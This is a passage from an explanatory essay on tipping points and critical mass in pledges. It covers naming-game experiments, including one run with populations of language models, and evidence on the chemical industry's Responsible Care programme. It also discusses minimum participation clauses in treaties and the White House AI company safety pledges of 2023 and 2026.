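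A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. Centola and colleagues assumed that people remember the names their last dozen or so partners used and choose the one that would have matched the most partners. If 15% of a group are confederates and everyone else uses the old name, the chance that at least six of someone's last 12 partners used the new name is about 0.5%. If 25% are confederates, it is about 5%. People who meet that many users of the new name may try it themselves, which exposes others to it more often, and some of them switch too. The new name spreads through the group only above the tipping point, where these converts win over others faster than they return to the old name.

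In the model, the tipping point for large groups is 24.3%, but only for people with that length of memory. A shorter memory lowers it, because a few chance encounters are then enough to change someone's mind. Centola and colleagues said they did not expect 25% to be a universal figure.

### When going first is expensive

The participants had nothing at stake except matching, since any name for a face was as good as another. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a harder case, in which a group would gain by changing its behaviour but the first people to change would lose money. The experiment involved 1,020 students in 54 groups, usually of 20. In each round, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but over the rounds a growing number earned more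 from green, until all of them did. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group was choosing the other colour. The first students to choose green therefore paid the largest penalties.

Let b be what a student gains by choosing green once she prefers it, p the maximum penalty, and q the share of others who have already moved to green. Choosing green instead of blue raises her expected penalty by p(1 − 2q), so she gains by switching when b is greater than that increase, which happens once q passes ½ − b/(2p). If b is 40% of p, for example, the tipping threshold is 30%.

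Some people still have to switch at a loss before the threshold is reached. In the model, these are people who believe that their example will make the change happen sooner. The researchers predicted that there would be enough of them for a group to reach a threshold of up to about 35%, but not one much higher. All six groups with a threshold of 30% moved to green, as did five of the six with a threshold of 23%. None of the six with a threshold of 43% did, even though everyone in them came to prefer green and could work out that the others did too.

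When Andreoni and colleagues let groups set the penalty themselves, their choices put the threshold at 40% on average, and five out of six groups stayed with blue. Students who had just lost a lot of money through a mismatch were particularly likely to raise the penalty.

Changing what people expected of one another worked better. With the threshold still at 43%, five of six groups moved to green after a poll in which students said which colour they preferred. A reward for the earliest movers produced change in only three of six groups, perhaps because it offered nothing to the people who had to follow them. Most of the students who went first would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. A pledge might have the same effect as the poll by showing potential signers that others also want to change.

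### Critical shares from 2% to 67%

The tipping point can vary much more than these experiments suggest. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by large language models instead of people. Each group had 24 or 48 copies of one model, and each copy had a record of its last few rounds. Two copies at a time chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't.

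Groups that started with no history usually settled on M, although a single copy with no history showed no clear preference. The bias came from how copies responded to their first few successes and failures. The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed copies that always chose the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed copies that overturned the convention for three of Meta's Llama models and one of Anthropic's Claude models.

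| Model | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The Llama 3.1 groups dropped Q without any committed copies, while the Llama 2 groups dropped M only when two-thirds of the copies were against it. The share of committed copies therefore mattered less than how readily the group would have adopted the new letter without them.

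These models date from 2023 and 2024, and language models are an unreliable guide to how people behave. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) makes this point in its review of the field and also cites theoretical work in which the critical share depends on how people meet in groups. The range in the table is still a good reason not to apply a percentage from one setting to another.

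### Why 25% and 30% are unrelated

The 25% in the naming experiment is the minimum share of unwavering people needed to change what everyone else does, when everyone gains by matching. The pledge study instead found an upper limit of 30% signers, above which a promise no longer affects the people who made it. Centola and colleagues could not have found such a limit because they instructed their confederates never to waver, whereas Bearman and Brückner measured whether signers kept their promise.

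The literature on conventions also includes a 30% figure. Centola and colleagues recount that qualitative studies of women in corporate leadership suggested gender norms would tip only when a minority reached about 30%. That figure is a minimum, and it may have made it easier to misremember the pledge study as having found a minimum.

A floor and a ceiling could both apply to the same school. Suppose that once a quarter of students had pledged, waiting became the convention for everybody. Non-pledgers would then wait as long as pledgers, so the pledge effect would fall to zero. In that case, reaching the ceiling would mean that the pledge had succeeded completely.

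People who did not sign change their behaviour if a convention has tipped, but not if the pledge has merely lost its distinctiveness. In Bearman and Brückner's main sample, non-pledgers first had sex no later in schools with many pledgers than in schools with few, so the convention had apparently not tipped. Among Black students in closed schools, non-pledgers' rate of first sex did fall by about 5% with each additional percentage point of pledgers, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

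### Organisations that gain by breaking a promise

In the naming game, nobody gains by using the old name once most people have dropped it. A company that has promised to run costly safety tests may instead gain most by skipping them while its rivals keep their promises. If it gains by skipping the tests no matter how many rivals run them, as in Schelling's many-person prisoner's dilemma, then no share of signers makes the promise self-sustaining. A company that kept its promise regardless would resemble one of the confederates in the naming experiment, but its rivals would have no reason to copy it and might take its customers.

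The coordination account applies again if customers, insurers or others penalise companies for not doing what most of the industry does. The formula from Andreoni and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large that penalty, p, must be. If keeping the promise costs a company c, then b is negative and the threshold becomes ½ + c/2p, which is always above half. When c is 40% of p, the threshold is 70%. With six companies, each would then gain by keeping the promise only if at least four of its five rivals did, and if two of the five gave up, the rest would gain by giving up as well. When c is greater than p, the threshold is above 100%, so a company would gain by giving up even if all its rivals kept the promise.

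Even this is optimistic if customers who dislike the delays switch to whichever company skips the tests, because a company then gains more from skipping them as more of its rivals comply. A group of six is also small for such a model, whose predictions Andreoni and colleagues found stable only for groups of about ten or more. In a smaller group, one unusual member's decision can determine the outcome.

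The identity account predicts that a promise will bind a company most while few others have made it. A company known as the careful one may attract staff and customers who value that, and would lose them by breaking its word. Once every competitor has signed, signing no longer sets the company apart. The theory gives little indication of how strong this motive is compared with the profit from breaking the promise. The school data on virginity pledges can't show this either, because teenagers who kept their pledges weren't competing for business with classmates who broke theirs.

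As more rivals in an industry sign and comply, a company may lose fewer sales by keeping its promise, but it also gains less of a reputation for doing so. Another signature could therefore make existing signers more or less likely to keep their promise, depending on whether they care more about lost sales or about standing out.

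## Responsible Care: a chemical industry pledge that every member had to sign

In 1989 the main trade association of American chemical manufacturers made signing Responsible Care, a safety and environmental pledge, a condition of membership, so every member was signed up from the start. For more than a decade the association required no outside check on whether members kept the pledge, and it says it never expelled anyone. Responsible Care is therefore good evidence of what signing a pledge achieves by itself among competing companies.

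### From Bhopal to a condition of membership

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The disaster also damaged companies that had nothing to do with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People didn't distinguish between chemical companies, except near the plants.

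The industry responded with Responsible Care, which began in the mid-1980s. By 2000, according to a case study by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it. The American version dates from 1988. A year later the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, voted to require it of all members.

Signers accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, including ones for preventing pollution, running plants safely and informing neighbours about risks. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

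Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the results. At first there was no deadline, and only a consultant saw each company's progress (Nash, *Industry Codes of Practice*, 2002). In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of laggards to one of its committees, which urged them to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of tougher penalties, because it limits how far competitors can punish one another.

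The participation share was 100% only if non-members don't count as peers. In King and Lenox's data for 1990, the 130 member companies were about 9% of all American chemical companies, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

### Who signed, and what happened to pollution

King and Lenox took their data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must by law report their releases of listed chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. By contrast, anyone who scores AI companies' compliance with their pledges has to rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

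The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. A company's score was the average for its plants.

Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and to specialise more in chemicals. They also tended to have dirtier plants than others of the same size and type, and to operate in dirtier branches of the industry.

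After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. The gap was small, about 6% of a standard deviation a year. King and Lenox also ran a fixed-effects analysis, which compares each company with itself before and after it joined or left. This also suggested slower improvement, but the result could have been due to chance because few companies joined or left. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had probably not helped, but were more cautious about whether it had done harm.

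The whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large cuts. The comparison with non-members shows that those cuts are weak evidence for the pledge's effect.

### Separating selection from effect

Selection made the virginity pledge look more effective than it was, but it could have made Responsible Care look less effective. If companies that found pollution hard to reduce were more likely to join, members would lag behind non-members even if the programme helped them.

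Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using instrumental variables, which affect whether a company signs but have no other influence on the outcome. Their main idea was that companies decide whether to join, while pollution comes from individual plants. An earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gave the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a Dow plant in New Jersey may make membership more attractive to the company, and membership then covers Dow's plant in Louisiana as well. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so differences in pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana can show the effect of membership.

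The published study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant owned by a non-member. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of lost progress.

The method fails if a company that learns to run one plant more cleanly applies the lesson at its other plants. It also can't be used for companies with only one plant. To include them, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger relied partly on whether a company had belonged to the association before the pledge existed, which could be related to pollution in ways apart from the pledge.

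The earlier working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. Its estimates ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. There is therefore stronger evidence that signing did not reduce members' pollution much than that signing increased it.

### Why poor performers gain from signing

Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts the people its makers least want. Suppose a clean chemical company has one serious leak a decade and a dirty one has five, but insurers and regulators can't tell them apart. They know only who has signed a pledge, so they judge every signer by the average. If eight signers are clean and two are dirty, they expect 1.8 leaks a decade from each, which makes a dirty company look much better than it is and a clean one slightly worse. If half the signers are dirty, the expected number rises to three,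 and a clean company has good reason to stay out.

The dirtier record of Responsible Care's members fits this account, but most of them had joined the association, which lobbied for them and provided other services, before it required the pledge. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence because they knew they would have to sign. They were also dirtier than companies that stayed out, though the difference was smaller than for the original members. But the companies that left were dirtier than non-members too, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean members were leaving to protect their reputations.

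Dirty companies may also have had a respectable reason for joining, since they had the most to learn from other members. But the slow progress that followed fits better with moral hazard, in which people take less care once they have protection. Members might face less scrutiny from regulators or campaigners, and so have less reason to spend money on cutting pollution.

### A signature that everyone has

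A signature helps outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones only if careless companies are less likely to sign. When an association requires every member to sign, the signature can't distinguish between members. It shows only that a company would rather sign than give up its membership. In the wider industry, where most companies hadn't signed, a signature was weak evidence that a company's pollution was worse.

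Share prices suggest that the programme improved the industry's reputation without giving members a better reputation than non-members. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King examined how 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same branch by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the programme began.

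The improvement came from accidents at members' plants, which hurt other companies' share prices less than before. Barnett and King thought this was because members had opened their plants to visitors and explained the risks, so an accident revealed less new information. But when an accident happened at another company, members' shares were no better protected than non-members', so a company could benefit from the better reputation without signing the pledge.

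### Fewer accidents

The best evidence for the programme concerns accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, before the association required outside audits. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

The size of this effect is uncertain. When the same researchers matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the earlier estimate. The earlier estimate depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by making companies more likely to join. That may be wrong if the same pressure also leads companies to replace old equipment.

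Still, both methods suggest a benefit, and it's plausible that a pledge without sanctions would work better for accidents than for pollution. Barnett and King found that an average accident reduced the responsible company's own share price by about 1.4%, and by a further 2.6% if an employee died. Companies therefore had reason to use good advice about preventing accidents, whatever their competitors did. Much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people, so a company that learns how to pollute less may still decide not to pay for the changes.

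### Outside auditors arrive

By 2002 the law covered much of what members had pledged to do. A 2013 draft of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, compared with 13% in 1988. The association replaced the codes with a new management system and announced that independent auditors would certify it. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

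King thought his research had contributed to the reform. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report as saying that his work with Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise". Studies of the audits are less encouraging. In the published version of their paper (2019), Vidovic and colleagues looked at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at other chemical plants, and found no discernible effect.

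*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found that certification had no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. These results concern only what certification added to membership. If membership had already prevented many accidents, for instance, the auditors may have had fewer left to prevent.

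The audits also did not fix the main weakness of the pollution code, which was that the programme set no limit on emissions. Auditors checked that a company had a system for setting goals and working towards them.

### When membership is worth something

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash defend voluntary programmes as "green clubs". A swimming club can charge for its pool because it can keep non-members out. A green club similarly reserves for its members the good reputation that comes with its name, and they earn it by meeting the club's standards. If those standards are demanding and the club catches members who ignore them, customers and regulators have reason to favour members, which gives companies a reason to join and to comply. *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* (Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash, 2019) applies the club idea to Responsible Care.

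Before 2005, Responsible Care had few of the features that make a club effective according to club theory. Its standards were vague, it had no compulsory outside monitoring, and non-members also benefited from the better reputation it brought. The theory would therefore predict its early failure to reduce pollution, and that failure isn't evidence against stricter clubs.

Potoski and Prakash's own evidence comes from ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside audits. They found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, according to a draft by Vidovic and colleagues. Another careful study found the same, but a third found no link between certification and lower emissions.

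This is hard to reconcile with the later history of Responsible Care, because the association modelled its certification on ISO 14001. The difference may be that companies choose whether to seek an ISO certificate, while all Responsible Care members had to be audited. Companies may make some effort to earn and keep a certificate that many competitors lack. However, selection could produce the same pattern if the plants that volunteer for audits were already planning to improve.

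The threat of expulsion may matter more than the audits. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a comparison by Lenox and Nash of four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 companies. Dirtier companies tended to join at least one programme, and cleaner companies another. The programmes that avoided attracting poor performers had a history of expelling members who didn't comply. With only four programmes, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

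### Whether sanctions were what was missing

King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions and contrasted Responsible Care with a programme in the nuclear industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. It has twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Participation was nearly complete there too, so a programme can be effective even when almost every company joins. But the nuclear industry had far fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, which would have made cooperation easier even without the threat of a shutdown.

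The pledge's wording is another possible explanation. A company could comply with the pollution code by making only token cuts, so compliance may have been high even if the pledge had almost no effect. In that case, stronger sanctions would have achieved little unless the association had also promised something more specific.

Responsible Care may also have affected non-members. King and Lenox found that after 1990 the annual rate at which non-members cut their releases rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about two. They suggested that the programme might have turned campaigners' attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the pledge achieved for the industry as a whole, though it would still have done little to change members' conduct.

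The association's members all signed together, so the case can't show whether the pledge had a critical mass or a ceiling. It does suggest that a pledge isn't guaranteed to work just because everyone in the group has signed. Having every member sign probably helped to prevent accidents, which companies had their own reasons to avoid, but it didn't make members cut pollution faster than companies that hadn't signed.

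## Agreements that take effect only when enough parties join

Organisers can set a critical mass for a pledge by including a minimum participation clause, under which the agreement takes effect only when a stated number or share of parties has joined. Until then, the parties that have signed have no obligations under it.

Economists use the term assurance contract for a promise to contribute that binds only if enough others make it too. On many crowdfunding sites, for example, backers pay only if the project reaches its target. Some AI companies have made safety promises that depend on what rivals do, and a proposed walk-out by AI researchers would go ahead only if enough of them joined. Most of the theory and evidence, however, comes from environmental treaties, almost all of which contain a minimum participation clause.

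### Three thresholds

By signing the Wait Until 8th pledge, American parents promise not to give their child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade at the same school have signed. The organisation that runs the pledge then emails the signers a list of the other families.

The threshold is a fixed number of families, so the share of a grade it represents depends on the grade's size. Ten families make up 40% of a grade of 25 children but only 4% of a grade of 250. The threshold also doesn't depend on who is friends with whom, so the ten children might be a close group or might hardly know one another.

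The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Article 16* of the treaty, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme, set 1 January 1989 as the starting date, on two main conditions. At least eleven states or regional organisations had to ratify the treaty, and together they had to account for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. If the conditions were not met by that date, the treaty would start 90 days after they were. The parties met both conditions in time.

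The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions. According to United Nations treaty records, 55 parties had to ratify it before it took effect, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The second condition counted only industrialised countries' carbon dioxide, though summaries sometimes shorten it to 55% of total emissions.

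Both treaties counted ratifications, by which states accept a treaty as binding, rather than signatures. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never ratified it, so its signature did not count toward bringing the treaty into force.

### A game with ten parties

Suppose each of ten parties gives up 10 if it restrains itself, and each party's restraint gives each of the ten a benefit of 3. If s parties restrain themselves, each of them nets 3s − 10, and each of the others gets 3s. A party that restrains itself alone has a net loss of 7, and three that do so together lose 1 each. Four gain 2 each, so four is the smallest group that gains.

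Without a clause setting a minimum number of members, even a group of four is likely to break up. A member that quits saves 10 and loses a benefit of only 3, so it gains 7 if the others carry on. Economists call it free riding when a party benefits from others' contributions without contributing itself.

Now suppose the agreement lapses if it has fewer than four members. When exactly four have signed, each is pivotal, because its departure would end the agreement and cut its own gain from 2 to zero. All four therefore stay. If a fifth party signs, no member is pivotal, and any member could get 12 by leaving instead of 5 by staying. Membership therefore settles at four, and the six outsiders get 12 each while doing nothing.

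Under a clause that requires all ten parties to sign, each party nets 20 if the agreement takes effect. Signing is also safe, because a party that signs while another refuses is no worse off than if it had refused too. The drawback is that any one party can stop the agreement from taking effect by refusing to sign.

| Minimum number of signers | Each signer nets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten | Refusals the agreement can survive |
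|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 18 | 120 | 4 |
| 8 | 14 | 24 | 160 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | no outsiders | 200 | 0 |

A higher minimum raises the total gain but also the risk of getting nothing. Suppose each party has a one-in-ten chance of refusing for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government. An agreement that requires all ten parties then takes effect only 35% of the time, while one that requires eight takes effect 93% of the time. But with the lower minimum, two parties can stay out and get 24 each while the signers net 14, so everyone has a reason to hold back in the hope that eight others will sign.

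### Why stable groups are often small

The threat that the agreement will lapse keeps members in this game, so they have to believe it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies what treaties can achieve when no third party can enforce them. Such a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning countries must find it in their own interest to join and stay.

By the usual test, a group is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists first used this test to study price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026).

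The ten-party game shows why few groups pass. Suppose there is no clause and the members decide together whether to restrain themselves. If one of four members leaves, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so their threat to stop is credible.

If one of ten members leaves, the other nine still net 17 each by continuing and get nothing by stopping, so they will probably continue even if they had threatened to stop. The member that left will then get 27 instead of 20. A second member then has the same reason to leave, and so on until only four remain. Writing a minimum of ten into the agreement does not solve this, because the nine could sign a new agreement with a minimum of nine.

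In Barrett's early models and those that followed, countries choose how much to cut their pollution, not just whether to cut it. Members of the agreement cut more when another country joins and less when one leaves, a mechanism that *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* compares to a carrot and stick. But members of a large group make deep cuts, so a country that leaves can save more than it loses from the others cutting less. Grabisch and colleagues report that, without added incentives, typically only two or three countries join in the early models. In a later version, at most four join, however many countries there are.

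These results depend on what a member expects to happen after it leaves. In the reasoning above, each member assumes that the rest will stay. Grabisch and colleagues describe later work in which countries consider who else would leave after them.

With that kind of foresight, a group of eight is stable in the ten-party game. If one left, the remaining seven would net 11 each, but any of them could expect 12 as an outsider once membership had fallen to four, so they would start leaving too. The first to leave would end up with 12, less than the 14 it gets as one of eight, so it stays. At the other extreme, some economists assume that any departure destroys the whole agreement. Under that assumption, all ten can stay together.

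Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argued that it is unrealistic to assume total collapse because countries renegotiate, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol had done several times in about ten years. He also concluded that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would bring the largest gains, a conclusion he called "depressing." When the gains are large, the temptation to free ride is often strong. Only a severe punishment would deter free riding, and severe punishments tend to hurt the countries that impose them.

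Real clauses are also weaker than the one in the game. The Montreal and Kyoto clauses set conditions for each treaty to take effect, but do not end it if members later leave. When Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty continued without it. A clause like this makes a country pivotal before the treaty takes effect, but gives it no reason to stay afterwards.

### How trade restrictions changed the Montreal Protocol

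To keep members in, the Montreal Protocol also banned trade in the restricted chemicals between members and non-members. Barrett argued that a threat like this can turn participation into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to join if enough others do.

Suppose that, in the ten-party game, each member refuses to trade with outsiders, and each refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 2. Apart from trade, joining still lowers an outsider's payoff by a net 7. With three members, an outsider loses only 6 in trade by staying out, so it does not join. With four, it would lose 8, so it joins, which increases the loss from staying out for the rest. Four members are now a critical mass from which membership spreads to all ten.

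A minimum participation clause is especially useful here because the first three members do not have to restrain themselves while they wait for a fourth. Once the agreement has started, the trade restrictions keep members from leaving, which the clause could not do.

The threat to restrict trade also has to be credible, since carrying it out costs members business. Barrett thought it was credible in the Montreal case because members feared production of the chemicals would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. He doubted it would work as well for climate change, because making almost any product releases greenhouse gases, and the restrictions might have to cover most of world trade.

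### A laboratory test

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested minimum participation rules on 72 people, who stayed in the same groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round they first voted on the minimum number of members an agreement would need, and could see one another's votes. They then decided whether to join, knowing how many others had joined or refused so far. Each member paid 10 towards a shared benefit if enough people joined, and nobody paid otherwise.

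In the standard version, each contribution gave each of the six people 4.5, so a contributor would lose 1 if two people contributed and gain 3.5 if three did. In another version, half the group got 5 per contribution and the other half got 4, which made little difference to the results.

For half the groups, all six contributions were worth having. These groups chose a minimum of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six people joined in 82 of those 86. Agreements formed in 102 of the 120 rounds (85%), counting those with lower minimums.

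For the other groups, contributions after the third added nothing. A group gained the most in total when three people joined and gained 3.5 each, while the other three gained 13.5 each without joining. These groups formed an agreement in only 57 of 120 rounds (47.5%). They chose a minimum of three members in 59 rounds, but the agreement took effect in only 28 of them.

Most of the failures were deliberate. In 29 of the 31 rounds in which a three-person agreement failed, the person who blocked it had voted for a minimum of three or more, and in 18 of these the vote was for exactly three. By blocking it, that person gave up a gain of about 3.5 and stopped the others from getting 13.5 without contributing.

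McEvoy and colleagues attributed this to a dislike of inequality. It may also have been a bargaining tactic, since someone who refused in one round could hope that others would join in the next. Either way, parties may reject an agreement that would benefit them if it lets others free-ride.

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), the published version of the study, reports that the minimum participation rule worked well when everyone was needed, but that players often blocked profitable smaller groups. McEvoy and colleagues suggested that this may be why many environmental treaties require full or nearly full participation, even where fewer countries would be enough.

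When all six contributions were useful, the groups earned 87.5% of the maximum possible. McEvoy and colleagues compared this with 22% to 60.5% in three similar experiments without minimum participation rules. The comparison suggests that the rule helped, but every group in this experiment had a minimum, so other differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap.

### Counting parties or weighing them

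The number of countries in a pollution treaty can be a misleading measure of how much pollution it covers. Suppose one country produces 55% of the pollution and nine others produce 5% each. If only the nine join, the treaty includes 90% of the countries but covers 45% of the pollution. Negotiators can avoid this by weighting each country by its emissions or consumption.

The Kyoto Protocol's two conditions for taking effect were met about two and a half years apart. Iceland became the 55th party to ratify in May 2002, which met the first condition. But almost all of the first 55 were developing countries, whose emissions did not count towards the second. That condition was met only when Russia ratified in November 2004, by which time there were 128 parties, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. The treaty took effect the following February.

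Weighting also gives large members more bargaining power. According to United Nations figures, the United States accounted for 36% of the emissions that counted and Russia for 17%, which left 47% for everyone else. The others could have passed the 55% threshold with either country, but after the United States withdrew its support in 2001, they needed Russia.

Russia used this position in 2004, when President Vladimir Putin promised to ratify quickly if the European Union supported Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization, as PBS (2004) reported. The other countries needed Russia's 17% whatever its reasons for joining, but its motive for ratifying gave little assurance that it would make costly cuts.

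Some treaties still count every party equally. The 2023 agreement on protecting wildlife in the high seas needed 60 ratifications from any states. It reached that number in September 2025 and took effect on 17 January 2026 (Cremers, Rochette and Gordon, 2025, *The high seas biodiversity treaty*). By September, the United States and China had signed the agreement but not ratified it. Under a simple count, no single large country can stop a treaty from taking effect, but the treaty can also take effect without the countries that matter most.

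*Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre* (2025), from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, discusses whether to combine a membership threshold with a funding threshold. The centre would help governments in disputes with foreign investors. Its draft statute would take effect only with a minimum number of members, probably 20, and enough money to cover an expected budget of $4.5 million. In one scenario, 21 members, including eight of the largest contributors, meet both conditions. In another, none of the largest contributors joins and 38 smaller ones provide the money.

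Weights are also harder to check than signatures. UNCITRAL notes that the official who receives ratifications normally just counts them and does not calculate whether members' contributions are large enough. The Montreal and Kyoto negotiators made this calculation easier by using figures from a past year, which no country could change by altering its output. Companies that wanted to weight a pledge would likewise have to agree on a measure, such as sales, and a year.

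### From signing to complying

A minimum participation clause removes the fear of signing alone. In the ten-party game, a lone signer who keeps its promise loses 7 without the clause and nothing with it. This follows from the rule itself.

A clause that sets how many parties must sign does not stop a signer from breaking its promise. Suppose all ten parties sign under a clause that requires all ten. Once the agreement takes effect, a party that secretly breaks its promise still saves 10 and loses 3, so it gets 27 instead of 20. The laboratory experiment could not test compliance, because anyone who joined an agreement that took effect had to pay.

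Barrett thought compliance was the easier problem. A member that cheats has no reason to do worse than behave like a non-member, so a punishment that would stop it from leaving should also stop it from cheating. When Russia threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the other parties implicitly threatened to restrict trade, and Barrett reports that this worked. But a country can try to hide its cheating, whereas it has to announce a withdrawal, so his argument applies best where others can easily detect a breach.

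Countries mostly comply with their treaties. Barrett suggests this may be because states feel obliged to keep their word, or because they sign only treaties that require little of them, which would be a form of selection.

A voluntary pledge lacks the legal force of a treaty. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* analyses a model in which each country promises to cut its emissions by an amount that depends on the cuts others make. If all the countries are free to break their promises, the promises become "cheap talk", and the countries pollute as much as they would have without them.

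The parents' pledge has no legal force, but parents may be less tempted to break it than countries are to break a clean-air agreement. A country can enjoy cleaner air while others pay for it, whereas a family may gain little by being the first to buy a smartphone. Wait Until 8th thinks parents often give in because they feel that every other child already has one. If so, each family that waits makes waiting easier for the others, and the parents of a group of friends could keep the promise without a penalty for breaking it. The list of names should help, provided the ten families include the children's friends.

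The organisation reported more than 130,000 pledges on a page it updated in December 2025. This figure does not measure how many families kept the promise. Parents can sign when their child is in kindergarten, about nine years before the end of eighth grade, so many recent signers have yet to face the hardest part. Those who sign may also be the parents who would have delayed anyway.

The clause could help researchers separate the pledge's effect from this selection. In a grade that stopped at nine families, all nine wanted to sign but none is bound by the pledge, while in a grade that reached ten, all ten are bound. Researchers could compare when children in the two kinds of grade got their first smartphones. The grades that reached ten might still have had keener parents or more persistent organisers, but the two groups would be much more alike than signers and non-signers.

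## The White House AI pledges of 2023 and 2026

The White House announced safety pledges by AI companies in July 2023 and again in September 2026. Neither pledge made a company's promise depend on how many others joined. The first grew from seven signers to 16 in a year, while all six signers of the second joined on the same day. A pledge that grows in stages should be more useful for finding a critical mass, because researchers can compare what signers do at different participation shares, provided somebody measures their conduct at each stage.

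### Eight promises in three waves

The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House described the promises as a "bridge to government action", and the companies meant to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

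Two of the eight promises were about safety before release. Companies would test their systems for dangers, with some help from independent experts, and share information about risks with one another and with governments. Two more were about security. Companies would guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which are all a thief would need to run a copy) and make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws.

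The other four were about public trust. Companies would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly what their systems could and couldn't do, give priority to research on social harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Some of these promises cost far more to keep than others. Good security for model weights is expensive and customers never see it, while a company that hopes to sell AI to hospitals already has a commercial reason to make it work on cancer.

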